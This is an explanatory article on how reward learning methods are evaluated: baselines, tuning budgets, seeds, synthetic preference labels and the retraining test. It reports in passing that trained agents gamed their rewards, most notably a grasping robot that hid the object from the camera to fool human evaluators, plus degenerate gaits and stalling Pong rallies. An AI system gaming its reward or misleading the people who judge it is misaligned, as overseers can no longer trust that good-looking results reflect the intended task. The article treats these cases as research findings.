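# Weak Baselines and Evaluation Practice in Reward Learning Research

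## What a reward learning paper compares, and with what

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and a rule called the reward function returns a number. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total of these numbers over time. Traditionally a person writes the reward function. Reward learning instead obtains it from human preferences, demonstrations or a language model, and researchers often report that agents trained on such a reward outperform agents trained on a hand-designed one. How much such a result means depends on how they set up the comparison.

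### How a reward trains an agent

The product of training is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The quantity that training tries to increase is the policy's expected return, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

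Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward function, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the expectation averages over randomness in the environment and the policy. A typical algorithm starts with a near-random policy, lets it act, records the rewards, and makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. It repeats this over thousands or millions of steps. One complete run is a policy training.

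The reward is the algorithm's only information about the task, but the behaviour an agent learns also depends on the algorithm and its settings. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues trained agents on a small grid of squares under thousands of different rewards, and some rewards that worked well with one learning rate or algorithm worked badly with another. *MLREF* (2026), which presents a method for assembling reward functions from reusable pieces of code, therefore overstates the role of reward when it concludes that the choice of reward entirely determines what an agent learns to do.

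### The reward and the task score

A designer wants the robot to pick up the object and cares about the return only as a means to that. The designer ultimately judges a policy by its task score, such as the share of attempts that succeed. Some researchers call this score fitness.

Training directly on the task score is often slow or hopeless because a success signal is usually sparse. It is 1 when the task is done and 0 at every other moment, so an agent that never succeeds by chance receives only zeros and has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore write a dense reward that also credits partial progress, and they mostly find it by trial and error. In Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

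Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that even a simple task can call for a reward that differs from the score. Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It scores one point for each step when it is not hungry. Drinking earns no points, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The simplest, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so it slightly penalized thirst, which the score ignores. Every reward function that beat the best of those ignoring thirst also penalized thirst. Performance peaked when this penalty was 0.04, and a reward that made quenching thirst too attractive kept the agent from eating.

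This separation leads to the reward design problem, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adapted to rewards written as code, and which remains the standard formulation:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(A_M(R))\right].$$

In this expression, the training procedure $A$ uses a candidate reward $R$ from the set $\mathcal{R}$ to train a policy in environment $M$. The task score $F$ measures that policy, and the result is averaged over the randomness of training. The best reward is the one with the highest average.

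The returns of two policies trained on different rewards are not comparable because each reward has its own units. Multiplying a reward by ten, for example, multiplies the return by ten without improving the policy. Only $F$ measures both policies on the same scale. How good a reward is also depends on the training procedure and the environment. Yu and colleagues caution that a test that judges a reward by the resulting policy is also affected by the quirks of the algorithm and chance events in the run.

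Instead of training a policy, researchers can check how accurately a learned reward predicts the correct values on held-out data. This takes less compute, but *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* gives a reason to distrust it. A reward with low error on the data can still produce a policy that falls far short of the best one, because training moves the agent into situations the data did not cover.

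Benchmark environments usually come with a reward already written, called the shipped reward, which also differs from the task score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which runs several automated reward-writing methods under one protocol, pairs shipped rewards with task scores as follows.

| Benchmark | Shipped reward | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm tasks) | Sum of terms for reaching, grasping and placing, scaled to 0–10 per step | Share of episodes in which the arm succeeds at least once |
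| HalfCheetah (simulated runner) | Forward velocity minus a cost for effort | Distance covered |
| HumanoidBench, walking | Upright posture times closeness to a speed of 1 m/s times low effort | Average forward speed as a fraction of 1 m/s |

Neither column is the same as what the designer intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces two simple scripts for HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much of the benchmark's shipped reward as the high-scoring trained policies.

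### One grasping task under three rewards

The robosuite toolkit for simulating robot arms includes a task called Lift, in which an arm must raise a cube from a table. The task score is the share of attempts in which the arm succeeds.

The sparse reward is 2.25 on each step when the cube is in the air and 0 on every other step. An untrained arm moves aimlessly and may never grip the cube, let alone lift it.

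The hand-designed alternative is a weighted sum. A reaching term rises from 0 to 1 as the gripper approaches the cube, a grasping term adds 0.25 when the gripper holds it, and a lifting term adds 1 when the cube leaves the table. Every movement towards the cube now increases the reward, so the arm can learn in stages, but it can also earn a high return without doing the task. An arm that grips the cube at once and never raises it earns up to 1.25 per step, or about 1,250 over an episode of 1,000 steps (ignoring discounting), with a task score of zero. A slower arm that spends 700 steps approaching, at an average of 0.5, and then holds the cube up for the remaining 300 does the task but earns only 350 + 675 = 1,025. An arm that lifts the cube immediately would earn nearly 2,250, so the reward still favours the right behaviour, but training may settle on gripping without lifting.

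A person who saw this happen would raise the weight on lifting and train again. The numbers in a hand-designed reward are choices of this kind. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* defines a similar task, in which the arm must bring the cube to within 2.5 centimetres of a target and hold still. The partial terms add up to at most 4 per step, and success replaces them with a flat 5, so the arm always receives more reward per step for succeeding than for stopping just short.

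Nobody writes the terms of a learned reward. A person might watch pairs of short clips of the arm and pick the better one each time, and a neural network would learn to give higher numbers to the kind of behaviour the person picked. This method can fail when the person misjudges the clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp things but instead held its hand in front of the camera, hiding the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the evaluators, so the learned reward favoured the behaviour. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth.

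All three rewards face the same test. One trains a policy on each, lets it attempt the task many times, and counts the lifts.

### Where learned rewards come from

Preferences are the first source. In the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person compares two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, each one to two seconds long. The link between these choices and a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests:

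$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers the first clip, and $\hat r$ is the learned reward, summed over the steps of each clip. Equal sums give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Fitting adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the probability for clips of equal length, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned reward to an average of zero. In *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) supplies the labels instead of a person, and the reward learned from them supplements one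 designed from knowledge of the task. Many experiments use synthetic preferences, which a program computes from the shipped reward.

Demonstrations are the second source. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of someone doing the task well and looks for a reward that would explain that behaviour. Many rewards fit any given recording, including one that is zero everywhere, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. The maximum-entropy version assumes that the demonstrator follows a trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\exp R(\tau)$, where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward, so better trajectories are more likely but lapses are possible. It then chooses the reward that maximises the probability of the recordings. *Masked IRL* (2025) still uses this objective, for robots that learn from demonstrations paired with spoken or written instructions. Adversarial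 variants train a second network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's and derive the reward from its output.

In the newest approach, a language model writes the reward function as a program. It reads a description of the task and often the environment's source code, and returns code much like the weighted sum for lifting a cube. *Eureka*, which reported beating expert-written rewards on most of its tasks, trains a policy under each of several candidate programs, keeps the best program and asks the model to revise it. Five rounds of ten candidates require fifty policy trainings before the final test. Some methods guide the revision with the task score, while others rely on a model's judgment of the agent's recorded behaviour and use the task score only at the end.

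### The possible opponents

Researchers can compare a new reward learning method with several baselines. The least demanding is usually the task score used directly as the reward, which Ma and colleagues include as "Sparse". Beating it shows that the learned reward gives the agent useful guidance before it succeeds, but where accidental success is rare, almost any sensible dense reward would beat it too.

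The shipped reward is the usual baseline, often labeled "Human". Beating it shows only that the learned reward trains better policies than one particular function, with one algorithm and its settings. A person might still have been able to write something better. The benchmark's designers may have stopped as soon as the task was learnable, written the reward for another algorithm, or aimed at something other than the score. For example, HalfCheetah's shipped reward penalizes effort but the distance score does not, so an agent trained on the shipped reward gives up some distance to save energy, which lowers its score.

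The reward shipped with an environment is a stronger baseline when researchers retune its weights, by hand or with a search program, using as many policy trainings as the learned reward received. If the learned reward still performs better, the gain probably comes from the new source of information and not merely from the extra search. A paper needs this comparison to support a claim that its learned reward surpasses human reward design.

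A control reward is deliberately uninformative about the task. It can be zero, constant, random, or the environment's built-in reward with its sign reversed. Beating it shows only that the reward matters in this environment. Without that check, a ranking of rewards may be meaningless, because a policy trained on zero reward might do as well as the others. This can happen when the policy learns from a fixed dataset of mostly good behaviour.

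Finally, researchers can compare their method with an earlier learning method, either an older way of learning from preferences or plain imitation, which copies demonstrations without any reward. Doing better than the earlier method shows progress among learning methods. Both methods may still do worse than a decent hand-designed reward, and readers cannot tell unless the paper includes that comparison.

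### Four places where a comparison can tilt

In the notation of the reward design problem, the gain that researchers report is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[F(A_M(R_{\text{learned}}))] - \mathbb{E}[F(A_M(R_{\text{baseline}}))].$$

The choice of baseline reward, $R_{\text{baseline}}$, is the most visible way to bias a comparison. The same learned reward can have a large gain over the sparse score and no gain over a retuned reward, with both results correct.

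The tuning budget does not appear in the formula, since it is the work that went into each reward beforehand. Suppose one side tries sixteen candidates and keeps the best, while the other enters the only version it has. The first side benefits from both real improvement and luck. If all sixteen were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest would on average be about 18 points above their common mean. Retraining the winner with fresh seeds (the numbers that fix the randomness of a run) removes the luck but not the advantage of having searched. The tuning budget also includes any time spent adapting the training algorithm's settings to one reward but not the other.

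The number of seeds also determines how precisely an experiment estimates the two averages. With the same spread of ten points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 8 points with three runs per side and about 4.5 with ten. A reported gain of 6 points would mean little with three runs per side and would still be uncertain with ten.

The environment fixes $M$ and, in most benchmarks, $F$. If a task is so easy that every reasonable reward solves it, or so hard that none does, $\Delta$ is near zero whatever the merits of the two rewards. Between these extremes, the choice of tasks can favour either side. Almost any learned reward will look good in environments whose shipped rewards were written carelessly, and an average over many tasks can hide that the whole gain came from two or three of them.

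## Learning from human preferences, with the hand-designed reward as judge

Most tests of preference learning follow the design of Christiano and colleagues, whose method developers later adapted for training language models. They took benchmark tasks that already came with a reward, hid it from the agent, and let the agent learn from comparisons between clips. They used the hidden reward to score the finished policies and to train other agents directly, whose results served as the baseline. Their stated aim was to do nearly as well as this baseline, not to beat it. OpenAI's announcement of the work made a much stronger claim, which needs different evidence: learning from feedback sometimes did better because "the human shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward".

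### The 2017 experiments

The tasks were eight simulated robotics problems and seven Atari games. While the agent practised, the software picked the pairs of clips on which several reward networks disagreed most and sent them to a person. It then refitted the networks to the answers and continued training the agent on the updated reward. Contractors gave most of the answers after reading a short description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per comparison. Each robotics task received 700 human comparisons and each game 5,500. The researchers also trained agents on synthetic labels.

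On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched the reference line, and agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels slightly exceeded it. The games were harder. Agents trained with synthetic labels matched or nearly matched the reference line on BeamRider and Pong but never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout. On Qbert, the agent trained with human labels did not get past the first level.

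Each synthetic or reference curve averages five runs on the robotics tasks and three on the games. Each human curve is a single run, so comparing human labels with the built-in reward on any one task gives weak evidence, especially since Christiano and colleagues found that learned rewards gave less stable and more variable results than the true reward. For two of the robotics tasks, an author of the paper supplied the human labels.

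The researchers took reinforcement learning settings that already worked well with ordinary rewards, which favours the reference line. On the robotics tasks they adjusted one setting, an exploration bonus, which they added when training on the learned reward. They removed the penalty for large torques from the shipped rewards, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Instead of ending an episode when a robot fell, they applied a penalty, because the ending would itself give the agent information about the task. The "true reward" in these experiments is a version of the shipped reward adapted to human judges.

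### Ant, Enduro and the backflip

In the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to move to the right, the human labels clearly outperformed the synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told the contractors to first consider whether the robot was standing upright and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The task's hand-designed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

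The human and synthetic labels therefore expressed different goals. The researchers had a helpful idea about how to teach an Ant to run, and they passed it to the agent by way of a sentence written for the contractors. They could have added the same idea to the hand-designed reward by raising the weight of the upright bonus, but they don't report trying this. The result shows that people can convey useful shaping through comparisons, but not that this works better than spending an hour adjusting the bonus. The result with human labels also again comes from a single run.

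Enduro, a racing game, gives points for overtaking. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes, so the baseline, A3C trained on the game's score, learned little. The human labelers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their feedback beat A3C. But it only did about as well as DQN, an older algorithm trained on the game's score, so its advantage over learning from the score depended on the choice of algorithm.

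The backflip is the only one of these cases in which someone wrote a new reward for the comparison. The agent is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. OpenAI's researchers trained it with about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time. They also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which they published as code. In mathematical notation it is

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b),$$

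where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the height of the body, $p$ a measure of how hard the joints push in the direction they are already moving, and $b$ the backward speed. The robot trained on this formula does flip, but the researchers called the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on feedback.

Two hours is more effort than most hand-designed baselines receive, so this one deserves some credit. Still, the formula has no term for landing, whereas the agent trained on feedback learned to land upright and repeat the flip. A third hour might have fixed the formula. The announcement does not report how many policy trainings the two hours included, a score, or the number of seeds. The researchers also judged the results by their own taste after supplying the preference labels themselves, which gave the agent trained on those labels an advantage. The best-supported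 conclusion is that an hour of comparisons can produce a good result for a behaviour that is easy to recognise and awkward to describe.

### Why the shipped reward is normally a ceiling

Most preference papers rely on synthetic labels, because a program answers instantly and costs nothing. This makes the comparison circular. Let $r^*$ be the shipped reward. The program prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ when

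$$\sum_t r^*(s^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r^*(s^2_t, a^2_t),$$

and the researchers then score the trained policy by its return under the same $r^*$. All the information in the labels comes from $r^*$, and no policy can score higher than the best policy for $r^*$. If the learning works perfectly, the agent ends up where a perfect learner with direct access to the shipped reward would have been.

An experiment of this kind can show how many comparisons a method needs to recover an existing reward, which is useful because human comparisons are expensive. But it cannot show that the learned reward is better than the hand-designed one, because it uses the hand-designed reward as the standard. If the hand-designed reward has a flaw, the synthetic labels reproduce the flaw and the final score does not penalize it.

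A reward learned from 1,400 synthetic labels produced slightly better agents than the true reward. This is possible because the reference line shows what one algorithm achieved with $r^*$ in a limited number of steps, which may be well below the best possible return. An agent trained on a learned reward can exceed the line if that reward is easier to optimise. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their procedure gives positive reward to any behaviour that high reward typically follows, so the agent receives reward earlier.

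Suppose that in a 25-step clip from the robosuite lifting task, the arm grips the cube for 20 steps and holds it in the air for the last 5. The sparse reward is 2.25 on each of those last 5 steps, or 11.25 in total. A learned reward of 0.45 on all 25 steps has the same total. The Bradley-Terry model uses only totals, so it cannot distinguish the two rewards from this clip. But the learned reward also covers the gripping steps, so an agent trained on it gets a learning signal before its first successful lift. Clips in which the arm grips the cube but never lifts it would move the learned reward back towards the sparse one, so the size of the benefit depends on which clips the agent produces.

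Better shaping is a plausible explanation, though the exploration bonus on the learned side may also have contributed. Either way, a person could get the same benefit by writing a denser reward with the same goal. Scoring above the line with a learned reward is evidence that the shipped reward was hard for that algorithm to optimise.

### PEBBLE and its upper bound

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons needed for preference learning. Its agent first explores without any task reward, earning a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. It then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience. The rewards stored with that experience become outdated when the reward network changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each change.

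The main experiments cover three walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with ten runs each. All the labels are synthetic. Lee and colleagues call SAC trained on the shipped reward an "upper bound", which is an accurate name in a circular test. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE reached this bound on the walking and running tasks. They also rebuilt the earlier method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer algorithm, PPO, and it did not reach the PPO bound even with more comparisons. Comparing each method with its own bound is sensible because SAC and PPO differ in strength whatever the reward. But the bounds had no exploration phase, and adding one to the rebuilt method improved it on two of the three tasks.

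These results support a claim about label efficiency. The paper's claim to improve on a hand-designed reward comes from a smaller experiment, in which Lee and colleagues gave the labels themselves. An agent trained on the Control Suite's reward for Walker, a two-legged robot, got the maximum score while using only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, another agent walked on both legs. The paper shows this difference with frames from the two videos. The Control Suite's reward could not have measured the improvement, because it already gave the one-legged gait the maximum score.

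This is better evidence for preference learning than a small lead in return would be. The shipped reward did not capture what the researchers wanted, and they corrected it in at most an hour without writing any code. But nobody tried the obvious alternative of adding a term for using both legs to the shipped reward, so the experiment compares a reward that someone adjusted after seeing the problem with one that nobody adjusted.

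### Simulated teachers who make mistakes

A program that always picks the clip with the higher return is also an unusually good teacher. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around less reliable ones. Their basic formula is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^*(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{2} \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^*(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right)}.$$

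Here $H$ is the length of a clip. When $\beta$ is zero, the teacher chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the teacher comes closer to always picking the better clip. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the end of a clip counts more than the beginning. The benchmark changes one property of the perfect teacher at a time.

| Teacher | Departure from the perfect teacher |
|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses by the formula with $\beta = 1$, so close calls often go the wrong way |
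| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two returns are close |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so the first step of a 25-step clip has about 8% of the weight of the last |

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the PPO-based method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They ran each combination ten times, tuned every algorithm separately for each environment, and also gave the reference algorithms the exploration phase. This comparison is more careful than the one in *PEBBLE*. PEBBLE still won in most environments, but both methods often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. On the four-legged walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the perfect one, which suggests that forcing a choice between near-identical clips is harmful.

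The benchmark's standard score for the walking tasks makes the circularity easy to see. It is the return of the preference-trained agent divided by the return of an agent trained on the shipped reward, so a score of 1 means that the two agents have equal returns. The robot-arm tasks are a partial exception because their labels come from the shipped reward but their score is the success rate. A learned reward could therefore in principle do better than the shipped one by a standard that neither reward defines.

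All of these teachers base their preferences on the shipped reward and differ only in how reliably they report them. Real people may want something else, as the contractors did on Ant, and no setting of $\beta$ or $\gamma$ represents that. B-Pref therefore measures robustness to careless answers, but not whether a method can learn a goal that the benchmark's designers left out of the reward.

### Two preference papers from 2025

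Later work has kept much of this design. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB2*, train three agents at once and reward some of them for behaving differently from the others, so that the clips a person compares are easier to tell apart. They report results on four Control Suite tasks with ten seeds and two navigation tasks with five. All the labels are synthetic. The baselines are other preference methods, mostly run from their official code with previously published settings. The researchers tested several values of their own method's diversity weight and number of agents on one task, Walker-walk, where the values used in their main locomotion experiments were among the best.

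Driss and colleagues also report one of their largest gains on Walker-walk. With a perfect teacher, PB2 and the strongest baseline, QPA, perform comparably. When the teacher answers at random for clips whose returns lie within 10% of each other, PB2 reaches a return of about 750 and QPA about 400. This teacher differs from B-Pref's Equal teacher, which they say it follows. The Equal teacher reports a tie, so the reward network learns that the clips are about equally good. A random answer labels one clip as better, and half the time it is the wrong one. The gain therefore shows robustness to a harsher teacher than the name "Equal" suggests. PB2 also takes more effort for the same number of labels, since it trains three policies and QPA trains one.

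The navigation results are noisier. In a maze task with 12 comparisons, PB2 averages 85.0 and PEBBLE 80.6, with standard deviations of 45 and 63 over five seeds, so the difference of about 4 points has a standard error of about 35. With 20 comparisons, PB2 leads QPA by 35.5 points with a standard error of about 15, which is more convincing.

The usual reward in the same maze task is based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which leads an agent into walls. To imitate human preferences, Driss and colleagues replaced it with a handcrafted reward that increases along the correct corridors. The preference labels therefore came from a reward that a person had already improved by hand. A natural question is how well an agent would do if it trained directly on this new reward, but the researchers do not list such an agent among their baselines.

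*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) uses human labels from earlier papers, with 100 to 500 pairs per dataset. The researchers randomly reversed up to 40% of the labels to simulate errors. Their method, SARA, combines all the preferred clips into one numerical summary and rewards the agent for behaviour that resembles it. The policy learns offline, from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. They ran eight seeds and took the policy-learning algorithm's settings from earlier work. The baselines include the Preference Transformer, a widely used reward network.

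SARA scores an average of 5.5 points higher than the Preference Transformer across six tasks and four label error rates, and it wins 16 of the 24 comparisons. The researchers report a significance test with $p = 0.0065$, but the test treats the 24 results as independent although each task appears four times. With unaltered human labels, SARA wins three tasks and loses three. Its advantage comes mainly from the conditions where 20% or 40% of the labels are reversed, which fits the paper's emphasis on robustness.

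The paper also includes an agent trained on the shipped reward, labeled "Oracle". Other methods often score higher than this agent, although it is supposed to be the ceiling. On a kitchen task with the original labels, the oracle scores 44.9 and SARA scores 64.8. On a hopping dataset of mixed quality, the oracle scores 80.8 and DPPO, a preference method, scores 108.1. Both gaps are less than two standard errors because the oracle's results vary widely between runs. Since people supplied the labels, these results are not circular like those from synthetic labels, and they could be real gains over the shipped reward.

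A less flattering possibility is that the learned reward has little influence on the result. On the same hopping dataset, SARA still does as well as the oracle, scoring 83.4, after the researchers reverse 40% of the labels, even though its learned reward then has an average correlation of only 0.13 with the shipped one. A control reward, such as a constant, would settle this, but the paper's main comparison does not include one.

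### Training a fresh agent on the finished reward

The online experiments above also don't show whether the learned reward works without the agent that helped to produce it. A preference-trained agent learns from a series of estimates $\hat r_1, \hat r_2, \ldots, \hat r_K$, each fitted partly to clips of the agent's own recent behaviour, and its score reflects the whole series. The agent in the reference line trains on one fixed reward throughout.

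McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested the final reward estimate on its own. They froze it, used it to train a new agent from random initial behaviour with the same algorithm and settings, and scored that agent by the true reward. The task was a version of HalfCheetah, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons collected in 50 rounds. For each training budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

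The longer the original agent trained between rounds, the better it performed and the worse the new agents did, probably because the mix of clips changed. With a total budget of one million steps, the original agent trains for 20,000 steps between rounds, so the comparisons cover poor, middling and good running. With eight million steps, it trains for 160,000 steps between rounds, learns to run well early, and supplies mostly clips of good running. The final reward is therefore based on few examples of poor running, which is how a new agent starts out. A researcher who extends training to improve the published score may make the reward worse.

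In the 2017 experiments, when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, some agents learned to play Pong by avoiding lost points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The learned reward was reliable only near the behaviour that people had compared. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar failure in a small grid world, even though the learned reward there was fitted directly to the true reward. The learned reward closely matched the true reward on the training data, but in a changed environment it would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

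It is unclear how general the retraining failure is. McKinney and colleagues did not find the effect of longer training in a simple grid world. In another grid, new agents trained on a single reward network sometimes earned almost nothing, while those trained on the average of five networks always did at least as well as the original agent. The original agents performed about the same in both cases, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the difference.

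If the goal is one good policy in one environment, the failure may not matter, because researchers can keep the original agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method is "at most" a way of learning policies from preferences. Anyone who claims that the learned reward is better than a hand-designed one needs to run the retraining test, since a hand-designed reward is tested this way every time someone trains on it with a new seed. Offline studies such as that of Rajaram and colleagues do freeze the reward before training the policy. But their policies learn only from recorded behaviour, so they can't collect new experience in the regions where the reward may be wrong, which makes the test easier.

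## How much a hand-designed reward improves when it is tuned

Most of the experiments so far compare a learned reward with a shipped reward whose weights nobody had tuned for the comparison. How well the shipped reward represents hand design depends on how much tuning improves it. A search program can test this by keeping the terms a person wrote and changing only their weights.

### A search over weights and training settings

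Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, ran such searches on four simulated tasks. They tuned the reward's weights, the algorithm's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor), or both. Each search has two levels. In the outer loop, an optimiser picks a set of numbers. In the inner loop, an agent trains from scratch with those numbers, and the optimiser uses the task score of the finished policy to pick the next set. In the notation of the reward design problem, tuning both means looking for

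$$(\theta^*, w^*) \in \arg\max_{\theta,\, w} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(A_{M,\theta}(R_w))\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the hyperparameters and $w$ for the weights. To tune only one of the two, the researchers held the other at its published value.

In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land as quickly as possible, and the search covers four reward weights. In Ant and Humanoid, a walking robot has to travel as far as possible, and the search covers three weights for each task. In Wipe, a robot arm cleans dirt off a table, and the search covers seven weights. The researchers trained agents with PPO and SAC, but used only SAC on Wipe. For SAC on Ant and Humanoid, they also tuned a factor that multiplies the whole reward, because SAC's exploration depends on the reward's scale.

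The optimiser saves computation by training many candidates briefly and running only the promising ones at full length. Each search uses as many training steps as 133 full runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. *Eureka*'s searches, with five rounds of sixteen candidates, also take 80 training runs. Dierkes and colleagues ran every search five times, retrained the best candidate from each with ten new seeds, and reported the median of the five median scores.

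The researchers took their baseline hyperparameters from published configurations, most of them already tuned for these tasks, and improved some further, so the starting point was not weak.

### What the tuning added

| Task and algorithm | As shipped | Weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC (distance) | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Humanoid, PPO (distance) | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
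| Ant, PPO (distance) | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Wipe, SAC (dirt removed, at most 142) | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| LunarLander, SAC (landing time, lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| LunarLander, PPO (landing time, lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

On Humanoid with SAC, tuning only the reward weights increased the distance by 61%, tuning only the hyperparameters increased it by 49%, and tuning both increased it by 84%. A learned reward that beat the default reward by 50% on this task would therefore be worse than the original terms with better weights, even though it would look like a clear success.

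On Humanoid with SAC, drawing the reward weights at random worked about as well as optimising them. When the researchers optimised only the hyperparameters, drew the weights at random and kept the best combination, the agent reached 5,913, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 6,033 of the full search.

The weights may explain why the gain was so large. Humanoid's shipped reward has a weight of 5 for staying upright and 1.25 for moving forward. In the best SAC configuration, the weights were 2.99 and 7.61, so moving forward counted about two and a half times as much as staying upright. Because the task score measures only distance, one could object that the search merely redirected the reward towards a goal its author had not chosen.

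This objection explains only part of the gain, because tuning still raised scores when Dierkes and colleagues measured the finished policies by the shipped reward. With PPO on Humanoid, agents trained on the shipped reward scored 10,016. Tuning only the reward weights raised this to 10,256, tuning only the hyperparameters raised it to 10,850, and tuning both raised it to 11,599. Training with better weights can therefore earn more of the shipped reward than training on the shipped reward itself, which preference learning papers treat as an "upper bound".

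Ant is a counterexample because, with PPO, tuning the reward weights alone gave a slightly lower score than the shipped reward, while tuning the hyperparameters added about 20%. The best PPO configuration found for Ant kept the shipped weights. On Wipe, tuning the weights added 7 points and tuning the hyperparameters added 31. A researcher who retuned the hyperparameters for a new reward on Wipe, but not for the shipped one, could report a large gain that had little to do with the reward.

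A failed search is weak evidence that a reward can't be improved. On LunarLander with PPO, tuning the reward weights slowed landings from 273 steps to 287. A second search, which penalised inconsistent landing times, tuned the same weights with the same budget and reached 223 steps, so the first search had missed better weights. On Ant with PPO, neither search helped.

Wipe also shows how the choice of score can hide an improvement. Agents trained with tuned weights removed more dirt than those trained on the shipped reward, yet their return under the shipped reward fell from 108 to 77. An arm that leaves some dirt but keeps touching the table until the episode ends can collect more of the shipped reward than an arm that cleans the table quickly. Using the shipped reward as the score, as many preference learning papers do, would have made the tuned weights look much worse than the shipped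 ones.

### Why the best weights depend on the hyperparameters

Dierkes and colleagues mapped how the best reward weights depend on PPO's hyperparameters in LunarLander. For each map, they paired one hyperparameter with one weight, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten agents at every combination, for a total of 100,000 agents. The best weight for approaching the landing pad changed strongly with the hyperparameters, the best weight for speed changed less, and the best weight for tilting mostly stayed near zero. In some maps, a small change in a weight determined whether training succeeded.

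One possible explanation is the discount factor. Suppose a spacecraft will receive a landing bonus 200 steps from now. The bonus is discounted to about 82% of its value with $\gamma = 0.999$, the baseline PPO setting for LunarLander, and to about 13% with $\gamma = 0.99$, the SAC setting. The reward for moving closer to the pad arrives immediately, so it is barely discounted under either setting. A distance weight that is well balanced against the bonus under the PPO setting may therefore be far too large under the SAC setting.

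Fixing the hyperparameters favours whichever reward they suit. If people tuned them with the shipped reward, any new reward starts at a disadvantage. The bias can also favour a new reward. A method that tries dozens of candidate rewards under fixed hyperparameters and keeps the best selects one that suits those hyperparameters, while the shipped reward may have been written for a different algorithm.

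Tuning the reward can even change the ranking of algorithms. On Humanoid, PPO travels farther than SAC with the shipped reward, but SAC travels farther with tuned reward weights and the original hyperparameters. A researcher who tested only the shipped reward would wrongly conclude that PPO can do better on this task.

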